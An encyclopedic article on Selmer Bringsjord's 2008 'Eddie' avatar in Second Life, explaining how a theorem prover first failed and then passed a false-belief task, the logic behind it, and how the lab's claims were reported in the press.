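# Eddie in Second Life: Selmer Bringsjord's logic-based synthetic characters and the 2008 false-belief demonstration

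## The Rensselaer project and the test it borrowed from child psychology

Eddie was a software-controlled avatar in Second Life, an online virtual world popular around 2008 where people act and type through on-screen figures. In March 2008 a group from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York, presented Eddie in Memphis at a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Eddie took a child psychology test of whether the subject can reason about another person's mistaken belief. It first gave the wrong answer typical of young children, then gave the right one after the researchers changed its logic.

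### The laboratory and logicist AI

Selmer Bringsjord, the logician and philosopher who led the project, had taught at RPI since 1987. By 2008 he headed its Department of Cognitive Science and directed the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab. He builds reasoning machines but doubts that they can have minds like ours. His 2007 article on the subject is titled "Offer: One billion dollars for a conscious robot; if you're honest, you must decline" (RAIR Lab publication list, 2022). In Scientific American's *Are You Evil?*, Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who knew the work, placed him "on the fringe of philosophy and computer science".

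Most of the team were students. *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008), a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute press release of 10 March, lists the doctoral students Andrew Shilliday, Joshua Taylor and Micah Clark, and the undergraduates Ed Charpentier and Alexander Bringsjord. The conference programme, AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference*, adds a seventh presenter, Dan Werner. Konstantine Arkoudas, a colleague who did not present, wrote a formal analysis of the same psychological test with Selmer Bringsjord that year. In *Researchers create child AI simulation* (2008), an article in RPI's student newspaper, The Polytechnic, Bringsjord said that he and Arkoudas believed they could spread the search for proofs behind Eddie's answers across many processors. IBM and other outside sponsors paid for the research, which had been running for more than a year.

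The lab works in the tradition of logicist AI. A logicist system stores knowledge as formulas in a formal logic and determines what to say or do by deriving further formulas from them. An automated theorem prover can derive these formulas. It is a program that searches for a proof of a given formula from given premises.

In a standard classroom example of the idea, an agent searches for gold on a grid of squares that also holds a monster, the wumpus, whose stench reaches the neighbouring squares. The program stores sentences recording whether the agent smells anything in each square it visits. It also stores general rules, such as that a stench in a square means the wumpus is there or in a neighbouring square. From a few such sentences, the agent can prove that the wumpus is in column 1, row 3, a square it has never entered, and avoid it. Bringsjord used this example in *Is It Possible to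 Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, an essay he gave as a talk in 2001, and mentioned that his students had built robots that win the game.

The same essay divides AI into logic-based methods and what Bringsjord called subsymbolic methods, such as artificial neural networks. These adjust large sets of numbers until the outputs are correct, and they contain no sentence that anyone could read as a belief. Bringsjord assumed that nobody still expected such methods to produce full-blooded game characters by themselves. The field nevertheless moved away from his approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Artificial Intelligence*, which accompany an entry that Bringsjord co-wrote, describe AI as a subject that logic dominated at first and that other techniques dominate now.

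### The "illusion of mentality"

The project began with a complaint about avatars in virtual worlds like Second Life. Bringsjord said in the press release that they depend on a user's keystrokes and "only give the illusion of mentality". Any mind an avatar seems to have belongs to the person at the keyboard. A convincing synthetic character, run by software with no person behind it, would have to believe, want and remember things for itself.

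Simple chatbots already ran without a human operator, but they worked by matching words. The digital-culture scholar Jill Walker Rettberg, who heard Bringsjord speak at her department, gave the example of a bot that responds to the word "music" by naming its favourite band. Such a bot has only a trigger and a reply, so it cannot work out an answer to a question its programmer did not foresee. Explicitly stated beliefs are meant to fix this. If a character's program contains the sentence "Anna thinks the door is locked", it can combine that sentence with others to predict that Anna will fetch a key, or that she won't bother to try the handle, without anyone having scripted either case.

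Bringsjord had argued for something like this in the 2001 essay, for reasons more literary than psychological. He thought no computer game was dramatically compelling in the way *Hamlet* is. Good stories turn on themes such as betrayal, revenge and self-deception, and a computer managing a story as it unfolds needs those themes in a rigorous form it can reason over. Good stories also need "doxastically sophisticated" characters, by which he meant characters able to reason over their beliefs about what others believe about beliefs, and so on. A character that responds intelligently to a player needs beliefs about what that player believes.

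Bringsjord was much less hopeful in that essay than the 2008 publicity suggests. He granted that existing techniques might yield virtual rats, parrots and chimps, but he could not see how a program that does just what its designers built it to do could have a person's free will, creativity and consciousness. To sharpen the point, he proposed the Lovelace Test, named after Ada Lovelace, who held that computers should count as having minds only when they originate things. An artificial agent passes if it produces some output by a repeatable process and its designer cannot explain that output by appeal to the agent's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions. He then set out an argument that worried him, which concludes that compelling interactive drama is impossible because it needs autonomous characters, such characters would pass the Lovelace Test, and AI agents fail it.

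Bringsjord responded by weakening the first premise. Perhaps drama needs only characters that *seem* autonomous, in which case the designer's job is to find ingenious ways of fooling the player. Seven years later he was complaining about illusions. The two positions are consistent only if free will and belief are treated separately, so that a designer can fake a character's free will while giving it real beliefs, as formulas from which its behaviour follows. Eddie fits that division. Its makers could trace each answer to premises they had written, so Eddie would fail the Lovelace Test, much as the theorem prover OTTER does in the essay's example.

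### Betrayal, evil and the character "E"

Eddie was part of a larger plan. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the team's theory was to rigorously define all the concepts central to a theory of mind, "including lying, betrayal, and even evil".

Before the Eddie project, Bringsjord and David Ferrucci built Brutus, a 1990s program that writes very short stories. According to Grand Text Auto (2008), Brutus starts from a definition of betrayal written in a logic-programming language. In that definition, one character has a goal, a second falsely promises to support it, and the first believes the promise. Without that belief, there would only be a broken promise that nobody relied on, so the definition requires a way to represent what one character believes about another.

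Evil followed in 2005 with a character called "E", the subject of a conference paper by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and four others that won a best-paper award. E embodied a working definition of an evil person, which Bringsjord drew mainly from *People of the Lie*, a 1983 book by the psychiatrist M. Scott Peck. As Scientific American reported it, the definition has these parts:

- The person planned some morally wrong action without prompting from others. Whether the plan succeeded does not matter.
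- The person hoped that it would cause considerable harm to others.
- If the person were willing to analyse the reasons for the action, those reasons would turn out to be incoherent, or else would reveal that the person knew the action was wrong and regarded the harm as a good thing.

Bringsjord called the last part the most important, and the researchers built their test of E around it. They took a case from Peck's book in which parents give their son the gun that his older brother had used to kill himself. In the lab's version, E's program includes the premise that E, not the parents, gave the boy the pistol. A researcher's avatar then interviews E in a virtual room about its reasons. E's reply is structured as a proof. Its premises are that the boy wanted a gun and that E owned one, and its conclusion is that E gave him the gun. The reply is chilling because it mentions neither the dead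 brother nor what the boy might do.

The interview was scripted, however, so it shows that the researchers could write a character to fit their definition but gives no evidence that the definition is right. When the story reached a wider public in the autumn of 2008 (Boing Boing's *Virtual evil* (2008) passed it on at Halloween), TechRadar's opinion piece *Virtual evil available for all* objected that evil depends on context and is not a quantity that can be isolated in a program. The objection about quantity is mistaken, because Bringsjord's definition concerns plans, hopes and reasons and does not measure an amount of anything. The objection about context is stronger, because the definition treats "morally wrong" as a term already understood, and the hard disputes are about what counts as morally wrong.

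E needed only beliefs about its own deeds. Lying means trying to make someone else believe what the liar thinks is false, so a program that plans or detects lies must also represent another mind's beliefs, even when they differ from the facts. Psychologists had a test for this ability, and the lab built Eddie to attempt it.

### The false-belief task

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to others and to use those states to predict behaviour. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their question led researchers to ask when children acquire one.

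True beliefs make a poor test. If Maxi thinks his chocolate is in the cupboard, and it is in the cupboard, a child can predict where he will look just by knowing where the chocolate is. Only when Maxi is wrong does the prediction reveal whether the child is consulting Maxi's mind or the kitchen. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built their task of 1983 on this point. In the retelling by Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, it goes like this:

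1. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and leaves the room to play.
2. While he is away and cannot see, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer.
3. Maxi returns.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

The right answer is the cupboard. Experimenters usually add control questions ("Where is the chocolate really?" and "Where did Maxi put it?") to check that the child has followed the story.

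Wimmer and Perner told two such stories to children between three and nine. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, because when the four- to six-year-olds went wrong, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases.

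Another part of the experiment bears directly on the Rensselaer plan. The story continued, and the protagonist now wanted either to deceive a rival or to help a friend. Children who had correctly identified his false belief also understood, 85 per cent of the time, that he would send the friend to the place where he wrongly thought the object was, and the rival to the other place, where it actually was. These children understood that a deception depends on what the deceiver believes, even when his lie happens to be true.

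Wellman and colleagues later pooled 77 reports containing 178 studies and 591 experimental conditions. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children up to about 41 months did worse than that because they consistently named the place where the object really was. Performance reached 50 per cent at around 44 months and was reliably better than chance from 48 months. It made no significant difference whether the person in the story was a doll, a drawing, a figure on video or someone in the room, which gives some support to staging the test with avatars. Children did better when the move was framed as a deliberate trick, but this helped at every age, and they still went from mostly wrong to mostly right as they got older.

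The regularity of the error matters to a logician. Braüner (2020), in *Incorrect Responses in First-Order False-Belief Tests*, argues that children who fail reason validly from their own perspective and so answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant. Because a mistake of that kind follows from premises, a theorem prover can reproduce it.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the child must also follow two characters and remember both locations, as Bloom and German (2000) point out. In experiments that measure where infants look instead of asking questions, children in their second year seem to expect a person to act on a false belief. Baillargeon, Scott and He, in *False-belief understanding in infants*, take this as real understanding. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, hold that something simpler than a grasp of belief could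 explain success on many such tasks. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) describe a stricter camp that accepts only correct answers to the classic questions as evidence of understanding.

Children go from mostly failing the classic questions to mostly passing them at around age four, so "reasons like a four-year-old" is an ambiguous description. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute told the press that children "age 4 and under" generally fail. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*, later put the failures at "younger than four or five". The curve that Wellman and colleagues fitted to their data gives a child roughly a one-in-three chance of answering correctly on the third birthday, 59 per cent on the fourth and 81 per cent on the fifth. By those figures, Eddie's wrong answer is more typical of a three-year-old, and most four-year-olds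 would have answered correctly.

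## How Eddie reached a wrong answer and then a right one

The Rensselaer team set its false-belief task around a table in Second Life. On the table were a teddy bear and two boxes, A and B. In front of it stood Eddie and two avatars with people at the keyboard. Call the person who handles the bear the mover, and the person who leaves the absentee. As The Polytechnic described the scene, it ran like this:

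1. The mover puts the bear in box A.
2. The mover asks the absentee to leave.
3. The mover shifts the bear to box B.
4. The mover calls the absentee back.
5. Someone asks Eddie where the absentee will look for the bear.

Eddie answered box B, where the bear really was. The researchers then changed Eddie's premises and ran the test again, and Eddie answered box A. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute told the press little about the change except that "in an instant, Eddie's mind can be improved".

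Unlike Maxi, who put the chocolate away himself, the absentee never touches the bear and knows where it went only from watching the mover. To predict what the absentee believes, a program therefore has to keep track of who saw what.

### Two videos and perhaps two stagings

In *AI in Second Life (post 1)*, an entry on a reinforcement learning blog, Satinder Singh (2008) linked to separate videos of Eddie's wrong and right answers. The video of the wrong answer puzzled Michael Littman, a fellow researcher, who called it "an odd demo" and thought at first that Micah, one of the humans in the scene, had got the answer wrong. Singh explained that the mistake was Eddie's.

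Futurismic's *Second Life artificial intelligence passes basic cognitive test* quotes a report with different props. In it, Eddie stands with two human-run avatars beside a red suitcase and a green one. One avatar leaves, the other moves a gun from the red suitcase to the green one, and Eddie correctly predicts that the avatar that left will look for it in the red suitcase. The logical problem is the same, but the reporter probably didn't invent the gun and suitcases.

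The lab therefore probably staged the task at least twice. A lecture handout, the University of Edinburgh's *Introduction to Second Life* (2008), gives the web address of the failure video, and the file name begins with the digits 20070810. If that is a date, the lab had filmed the wrong answer by 10 August 2007, which left seven months to stage the task again before the Memphis conference. The bear may belong to the failure video and the gun to the later success. However, no account mentions both sets of props, and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described the right answer as coming from a repeat of the same test, so a second staging is unproven.

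### From typed English to simulated keystrokes

Software controlled Eddie in place of a human player. According to Engadget's *AI hits Second Life* (2008), the software followed what people typed, moved the avatar and typed its replies.

According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the team wrote procedures that turned conversational English into formulas, which it called the "native language" of the theorem prover. If someone types "Where will he look for the bear?", the procedures might produce a formula with a gap in it, such as LooksIn(absentee, x). The prover then searches for a box x that makes the formula follow from the premises. Finally, the software simulates the keystrokes a human player would make to type the answer.

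The lab's publicity was vague about the language step. Singh guessed that it was rudimentary and worked only in "fairly narrow scripted settings", which is plausible, since only the experimenters talked to Eddie in the test. The lab did have broader language software. Bringsjord and colleagues (2008) described Slate, a reasoning system for students and professionals that reads and generates English, but neither they nor the press office connected it with Eddie.

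It is also unclear how Eddie "saw" anything. The press release describes a way to convert English sentences into logic, but not events such as a bear changing boxes or an avatar walking away. The software might have read these events from the virtual world's data, or the researchers might have typed them in. The right answer depends mostly on who saw what, so a program that is given those facts has less to infer.

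Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute did not name the prover. A slide caption for the Second Life demonstration in Bringsjord's *Modeling the Mind with Logic* (2009) mentions real-time communication with "ATP", the usual abbreviation for automated theorem proving. The prover apparently ran during the scene, so the team had not simply stored the answers in advance.

A live connection leaves the prover little time to search for a proof. The prover combines premises into new formulas, then combines those with further premises, and most of the results don't help. For logics that can express "all" and "some", no program can decide in every case whether a formula follows from given premises, so a search for a proof that does not exist may never stop. Eddie's search stays small because it involves only one bear and two boxes. In iTnews' *Child-like intelligence created in Second Life*, Bringsjord explained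 that reasoning from formal logic is not automatically fast and needs clever engineering and powerful hardware. His team was already struggling with how to sort the knowledge that a character accumulates as it matures.

### Why belief needs an operator of its own

Bringsjord's 2009 slides describe a method of dissecting a piece of impressive thinking, formalising it in a logical system, and then writing a program. For the false-belief task, the formalisation appears in a companion paper by Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008), *Toward formalizing common-sense psychology*. The RAIR Lab's publication list includes their 2009 article on the subject, "Propositional Attitudes and Causation", whose title names the two things the logic has to handle.

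Causation comes in because events change where things are. For this the two authors used the event calculus, a formalism for what events make true and for what stays true until another event changes it. Putting the bear in box A starts the condition "the bear is in A". Moving it ends that condition and starts "the bear is in B". A general law covers the time in between. In a standard notation, HoldsAt(f, t2) follows from these premises:

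- Happens(e, t1): event e happens at time t1.
- Initiates(e, f, t1): that event starts condition f.
- t1 < t2: time t2 is later.
- ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2): no event between the two times ends f.

Because of this law, the programmer does not have to state, for every moment, that the bear has not moved. Other researchers at the AGI Conference in Memphis were working on similar problems. The programme lists Eddie in a session on "Virtually Embodied AI" along with a talk by Martin Magnusson and Patrick Doherty, who used a logic of action and time to answer questions in an adventure game.

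The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives "Galileo believes that the earth moves" as an example of a sentence that reports a propositional attitude. Arkoudas and Bringsjord's logic has operators for seeing, knowing and believing. B(a, P) means that agent a believes P.

Belief needs special treatment because ordinary logic treats two names for the same thing as interchangeable. If the masked man is Anna's neighbour, and the masked man robbed the bank, then Anna's neighbour robbed the bank. But the names are not interchangeable inside a belief. Anna may believe that the masked man robbed the bank without believing that her neighbour did, because she does not know that they are the same person.

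The same problem arises with the bear. After the move, the bear's location is box B, but the absentee believes the bear's location is box A. If the program could replace "the bear's location" with "box B" inside that belief, it would conclude that the absentee believes box B is box A. A belief operator prevents this by blocking such replacements within its scope.

A seemingly simpler approach treats knowing and believing as relations between a person and a quoted sentence. This also blocks the swap, because "the masked man" and "my neighbour" are different words, but it risks a paradox. Arkoudas and Bringsjord's references include an article on it, C. Anthony Anderson's "The Paradox of the Knower". A language that can name its own sentences can contain the sentence "Someone knows that this sentence is false." If the sentence is true, someone knows that it is false, and nobody can know what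 isn't so. It must therefore be false. But anyone who follows this argument knows that the sentence is false, which makes it true. An operator applies to a formula, not to its name, so it does not by itself provide a way to write such a sentence.

Braüner describes the result as a "many-sorted first-order modal logic". "Many-sorted" means that it separates different kinds of things, such as agents and events, and "modal" refers to operators like B. He also notes that Arkoudas and Bringsjord ran their version in an *interactive* theorem prover, where a person guides the proof. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, however, called Eddie's prover automated. The companion paper is therefore good evidence of the kind of reasoning the lab had in mind, but weaker evidence of the code that ran in Second Life.

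The logic had uses beyond the false-belief task. Bringsjord introduced it in his 2009 slides as the "Socio-Cognitive Calculus", then turned to a puzzle about three wise men. Two of them admit in turn that they don't know the answer, and the third works it out from their admissions. The slides mention an algorithm that solves the puzzle for any number of men, with a proof that its reasoning is sound. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, a 2017 paper from the lab, uses a calculus of this general type in a planned "smart" room that would reason about its occupants' attitudes.

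### Deriving both answers

The derivations below are a reconstruction from the lab's published descriptions and the standard event calculus. They do not reproduce Eddie's original axioms.

In both runs, Eddie watches everything. When the mover puts the bear in box A, Eddie believes it is there. When the mover moves it to box B, the event calculus ends the condition that the bear is in A and starts the condition that it is in B, so Eddie now believes it is in B. The runs differ in what Eddie concludes about the absent character.

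In the first run, no premise connects the absentee's beliefs with what the absentee has seen:

1. Eddie believes that the bear is in box B.
2. Eddie's own belief carries over to the absentee, which gives B(Eddie, B(absentee, bear in B)).
3. People look for a thing where they believe it is.
4. Eddie concludes that the absentee will look in box B.

The carrying over in step 2 requires a premise, because a prover with no premises about the absentee's beliefs cannot prove anything about them, and Eddie would have had no answer to give. The lab might have written a premise that others believe whatever Eddie believes. It might also have left out the absentee's beliefs and had Eddie reason that people look for things where the things actually are. Both versions produce the answer "box B", so the answer does not show which one the lab used. Both also fit Braüner's diagnosis that children who fail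 the test reason validly from their own perspective.

For the second run, the researchers added what can be called the perspective rule. An agent who sees an event comes to believe in its result, and an agent who doesn't see it keeps the beliefs they had before. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Eddie believes that the absentee saw the bear go into box A.
2. By the perspective rule, B(Eddie, B(absentee, bear in A)).
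3. Eddie believes that the absentee was away when the bear moved, and so did not see it move.
4. Beliefs persist until the agent sees a change, so B(Eddie, B(absentee, bear in A)) still holds when the absentee returns.
5. People look for a thing where they believe it is.
6. Eddie concludes that the absentee will look in box A.

Eddie still believes that the bear is in B. This does not contradict step 4, where "bear in A" appears only as something the absentee believes.

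The conclusion of step 4 appears in later work from the lab. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu list the main beliefs involved in passing the test, and one line of their table reads "a believes a2 believes o is in b1". Replace a with Eddie, a2 with the absentee, o with the bear and b1 with box A, and the two formulas match. (Another line has a1, who has just moved the object out of b1, believing that it is still there. That conflicts with the story and is probably a slip for a2.)

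Two steps of the second derivation rely on assumptions that are easy to miss. Step 3 assumes that someone who has left cannot see in. The step would fail if the absentee had peeked, which is how Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's harder versions of the task, with more layers of belief about belief, begin. Step 4 assumes that the absentee, who saw the bear go into box A, expects things to stay where they are unless something moves them. Otherwise the absentee would have no reason to believe later that the bear is still there. This is the same law of the event calculus that Eddie uses, so Eddie has to believe that the absentee reasons by it too.

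A logic can allow for this by making the law common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's later prover has an operator for common knowledge.

### What the researchers changed between the runs

Futurismic reported that some people were unimpressed because Eddie's reasoning engine "has to be seeded with a simple logical statement" before it can pass. In classical logic, an extra premise never cancels a proof, so adding a statement could not by itself remove an answer Eddie had already proved. If Eddie could prove in the first run that the absentee would look in box B, Eddie could still prove it after the researchers added the perspective rule, along with the right answer.

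The researchers had two natural ways around this. They might have deleted the premise that carried Eddie's beliefs over to other people when they added the new one. Or they might have made that premise a default, which the software used only when the prover found no more specific belief for the absentee. A default fits the word "seeded" better, because one added statement is then enough to change the answer, though a blogger's summary is weak evidence about code. Others had already used defaults of this kind for the false-belief task. Braüner notes that Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen analysed it with "non-monotonic" reasoning, in which an earlier conclusion can be withdrawn in light of new information.

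Either way, the researchers made the change themselves, and critics objected to this. Singh wrote that Eddie succeeded "after having learned", but Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described only an instant improvement, not learning. Psychologists want to explain how children get from the wrong answer to the right one, and programs of the time did little to explain it. Bringsjord's 2009 slides quote Noah Goodman and colleagues, who built a statistical model of the change in children and conceded that their agent "had only to choose the best of two known models", a choice the researchers made for Eddie.

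Bringsjord and Govindarajulu credit two earlier computer models of the test, one by Wahl and Spada in 2000 and one by Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis in 2007. Both used explicit statements but no formal logic. They claim that their own lab, which built Eddie, was the first to model both failing and passing robustly in formal logic, in work from around 2007. That claim fits what Eddie did, since a small change in the premises was enough to switch Eddie between failing and passing.

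Braüner points out that Arkoudas and Bringsjord's logic is limited because its proof rules do not explicitly represent the shift from one's own perspective to another person's. His own system has rules for temporarily taking the absentee's perspective, drawing a conclusion there and bringing it back to one's own. He connects this with simulation theory in psychology, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place, as a chess player might picture the board from the opponent's side. A rival view, "theory-theory", holds that people apply something like a theory of how minds work. The perspective rule belongs with theory-theory, because Eddie predicts the absentee's belief from a general law about what people believe after seeing things, without ever taking the absentee's place.

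## What the laboratory claimed and what the press reported

In the spring of 2008, Bringsjord and his team made some modest claims about testing an idea and some much larger ones about a character that might soon convince a human judge that it was a person. The evidence from Eddie supports the modest claims much better than the larger ones, but newspapers and websites often did not distinguish between them.

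### From a trial run to characters that manipulate players

The most cautious description appeared in the campus newspaper, The Polytechnic, which wrote that the project had reached its second stage "with a proof-of-concept and demonstration" and called Eddie the groundwork for something larger. Bringsjord told iTnews that Eddie was only the first step in a "divide-and-conquer" strategy. The claim that Eddie was a proof of concept is easy to defend. A proof of concept has to show only that an idea can work, and Eddie showed that a theorem prover connected to a virtual world could produce both the typical mistake and the right answer from written premises.

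Bringsjord said he wanted agents that were "more interesting and useful by their ability to ascribe mental states" to others, for use in games, education and homeland defence. His best example was negotiation with a terrorist who holds a hostage. He told iTnews that negotiators prepare for this with textbooks and playacting, and he proposed a simulated hostage-taker with "the ability to reason in earnest about your mind". The lab was considering building one as a demonstration.

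False beliefs would matter in such a scene. Suppose the hostage-taker moves the hostage to another room without the trainee seeing. A well-designed character should expect the trainee to send officers to the first room, and should plan accordingly. The problem has the same form as the one with the bear and the two boxes, and a scriptwriter could not write a line for every version of it.

Bringsjord's "ultimate goal" was to place the characters in a form of the holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* where people walk among lifelike projections of places and characters. It would combine Rensselaer's new supercomputing centre with its arts centre, which was equipped for immersive sound and images. In *Get Real!*, an Associated Press story from May 2008, he imagined projected subway stops and city streets where emergency workers could train. Second Life was an easier place to start. Michael Mateas,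 a computer scientist at the University of California at Santa Cruz, told AP that virtual worlds let researchers make progress without first solving the hardest problems, such as creating a virtual human. The lab reported no trial with players or trainees, so the case for usefulness rests on examples like the hostage scene.

Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute also promised that the lab's characters would one day predict what human players do and manipulate them. Eddie already predicted where a human-run avatar would look. To manipulate someone, a character could use the same premises to reason backward from a desired action. To get the absentee to look in box B, for example, it could search for an event that would make the absentee believe the bear is there. Under the perspective rule, it could let the absentee watch the bear go into box B, then move the bear once the absentee has gone. This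 would require a goal and a planning procedure, and nobody reported that Eddie had either.

The claim about human players is also hard to reconcile with Bringsjord's statement in the same press release that he was not trying to build "a computational theory that explains and predicts actual human behavior". A character might manipulate players without a theory of how they think, but it would have to predict correctly what they will do, and real players forget things, guess and suspect tricks. Eddie's prediction was about an experimenter playing a part.

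Bringsjord saw dangers in this line of work. In *Dumb Humans and Ruthless Machines (Part 3)* (Melito, 2008), interviewers for the engineers' website CR4 asked him whether it could lead to the world of *The Terminator*, and he admitted that "it is a step in that direction". He worried most about armed drones, and said that humanity needed "a form of mechanized ethics" before it was too late.

### Genuine mental states in a zombie

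Writing for the Memphis conference, the researchers claimed that truly convincing characters must have "genuine mental states", and that only a formal theory of mind could produce them. They compared the usual way of building characters to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour in terms of stimuli and responses. They argued that characters built this way might be adequate as long as a person controlled them and made up for the missing mental states.

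Later that month, Bringsjord said something that seems to contradict this: "We're trying to engineer zombies" (Melito, 2008, *Engineering Zombies (Part 1)*). In philosophy, a zombie behaves as if it had a mind but has no conscious experience. He thought the word applied to any AI. Melito titled the next part of the interview "Engineering Synthetic Minds".

Whether a zombie can have genuine mental states depends on what a mental state is. If it is a representation used in reasoning, Eddie's belief about the absentee qualifies, because the prover combines it with other formulas to reach an answer, and a different belief leads to a different answer. A chatbot that responds to "music" with the name of a band has no such representation. On this reading, "genuine" distinguishes Eddie from the chatbot, and the comparison with behaviourism makes sense because the researchers were objecting to missing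 structure, which builders can give a zombie.

If a mental state has to be conscious, the claim contradicts what Bringsjord has long believed. Aarhus University introduced him as a speaker who claims to have deduced from the armchair that the human mind "will forever be superior" to machines. He had not softened his view by 2025, when he discussed on the podcast Mind Matters a paper in which he argues that the human person has an immaterial aspect. He therefore probably did not mean that Eddie was conscious. He worded the press release more carefully than the conference material, saying that avatars would have states that are "correlates to those experienced by humans", which need not be experiences themselves.

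Bringsjord calls his way of setting the question of experience aside Psychometric AI. It replaces a question such as "Can a robot be self-conscious?" with "Can a robot pass this particular test of self-consciousness?", which engineers can settle by building one. The clearest example comes from Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, written for a robotics conference in 2015. They took a puzzle from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each receive a pill, which may be a harmless placebo or a "dumbing" pill that takes away the power of speech. Each robot must work out which kind it got. With three small humanoid robots, the test went like this:

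1. The tester taps sensors on the robots' heads, which stands for swallowing the pills. Two robots are now mute, but no robot knows which.
2. The tester asks, "Which pill did you receive?"
3. Each robot's theorem prover tries to prove that the robot did not take a dumbing pill. Each attempt fails, so each robot tries to say "I don't know".
4. Only one robot hears itself speak, and it adds that fact to its stored knowledge.
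5. It already knows that a dumbing pill prevents speech. It can now prove that it did not take one, and it corrects its answer.

The robot has to recognise that the voice was its own, which is why Floridi connects the puzzle with self-consciousness. But Bringsjord and colleagues said near the start of the paper that Bringsjord does not believe the robots are self-conscious, because true self-consciousness would require conscious experience, which he holds no mere machine can have. Machines are all zombies, they wrote, but "these zombies can be engineered to pass tests". They added that some of the co-authors might reject his view, but that this made no difference to the engineering. They also traced the robots' logic back to the lab's work on the false-belief test, so the distinction between passing a test and having conscious experience naturally applies to Eddie too.

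Psychometric AI complicates the complaint about behaviourism, because a test is also based on inputs and outputs. A program that stored the words "box A" as its reply would pass the false-belief task as well as Eddie did. Floridi's puzzle avoids this problem because it requires a proof with the answer, so the tester also examines the reasoning. The false-belief task requires no proof, so an observer has to look at the program as well as the answer to credit Eddie with a belief.

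### The Turing test planned for October 2008

Bringsjord told his CR4 interviewers that "the best you can do" is to convince people that an AI is human. The Turing test measures this. In the version Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. On 14 March 2008, four days after the press release about Eddie, the trade paper EE Times reported that the lab hoped to pass the test. According to The Kurzweil Library's summary of that story, *AI researchers think 'Rascals' can pass Turing test* (2008), success might be possible "in a limited way". Engadget's *"Rascals" AI could pass Turing test* gave the date of the attempt as October 2008.

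RASCALS stood for "Rensselaer Advanced Synthetic Architecture for Living Systems". Engadget took it for the name of a bot, but an architecture is a design for software, and Melito reported that it was the former name of the lab's whole project on synthetic characters. Eddie and the character planned for October therefore probably came from the same project.

The team planned to copy one person in detail. Engadget reported that they had based the character's thoughts about itself and others on a graduate student. Bringsjord said that they were building a knowledge base of the student's background, "where he went to school, what his family is like, and so on". A judge would talk to the character's avatar in a virtual world. The character was also supposed to handle more layers of belief than Eddie needed, including what other people believe about the beliefs of others.

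This made some sense, because one student's life is a much smaller subject than everything two people might discuss, and the answers to many questions about it follow from a manageable number of stored sentences. If the judge asks whether the student has ever lived near the sea, the prover can deduce the answer from a list of his home towns and some geography.

But the judge would have to stay on the subject. One commenter on Slashdot's *AI Researchers Say 'Rascals' Might Pass Turing Test* complained that nobody had defined the limits of the "limited version", and offered questions that would defeat it, such as "Would you rather be a fireman or an astronaut, and why?" That question can't be answered from the student's school records. Another commenter pointed out that the plan seemed to leave out the human rival, so the judge would have nobody to compare the machine with.

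The lab put much of its hope in faster computing. newsguy, in *Can Blue Gene pass the Turing test with some Star Trek help?*, a post on a technology forum, understood the researchers to think that they had the algorithm and needed only a supercomputer to run it in real time. Rensselaer's centre had IBM Blue Gene machines with 32,768 processors between them. The Slashdot commenter who asked about firemen objected that a program that needed a month to produce a human-level reply would already be impressive, and that nobody had one. This was a good objection in 2008, because a faster computer finds a proof sooner if the premises allow one but does not supply missing premises.

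Bringsjord himself told CR4 that "the characterization is very shallow" in stories told by machines, which Melito attributed to AI's lack of emotion. If Melito is right, a faster theorem prover would not fix this weakness either.

No report of the October test is known. In June 2011 a reader of GlobalSpec (2008), which had reposted Engadget's item under the same title, looked for one by searching for RASCALS and its full name. The search returned 55 results, and those the reader could read all seemed to date from around March and April 2008. The well-publicised Turing test held in October 2008 was a different one, the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs. The finalists named in *An Upcoming Turing Test* (2008) include Elbot and Eugene Goostman but not RASCALS. Strickland (2008) reported in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* that none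 of the five programs that competed fooled the required 30 per cent of the judges. The Rensselaer team may have postponed its own test, dropped it, or held it without publishing the result.

### What reporters made of Eddie

Websites that spring differed on whether Eddie had passed or failed the false-belief test. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had described two runs, one with each result. Engadget mentioned only the video of the wrong answer, while Futurismic announced in its headline that the software "passes basic cognitive test". The press office had made this confusion likely by presenting Eddie's mistake as a success, since it showed him reasoning like a four-year-old child.

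Writers also disagreed about how Eddie got from one answer to the other. The press release says that his mind "can be improved" without saying who improves it, and some readers, including Satinder Singh in *AI in Second Life (post 1)*, concluded that he improved it himself. A lecturer at the University of Edinburgh told students that an AI agent in Second Life, unlike an ordinary avatar, would learn from its own experiences there, and gave Eddie as the example. Oliver (2008), in *Your Pal in Second Life May Be a Robot*, wrote that the researchers had raised Eddie to the level of a toddler by "training" him. Nothing the lab published supports any of these accounts. Futurismic's remark about seeding the engine came closest to the facts.

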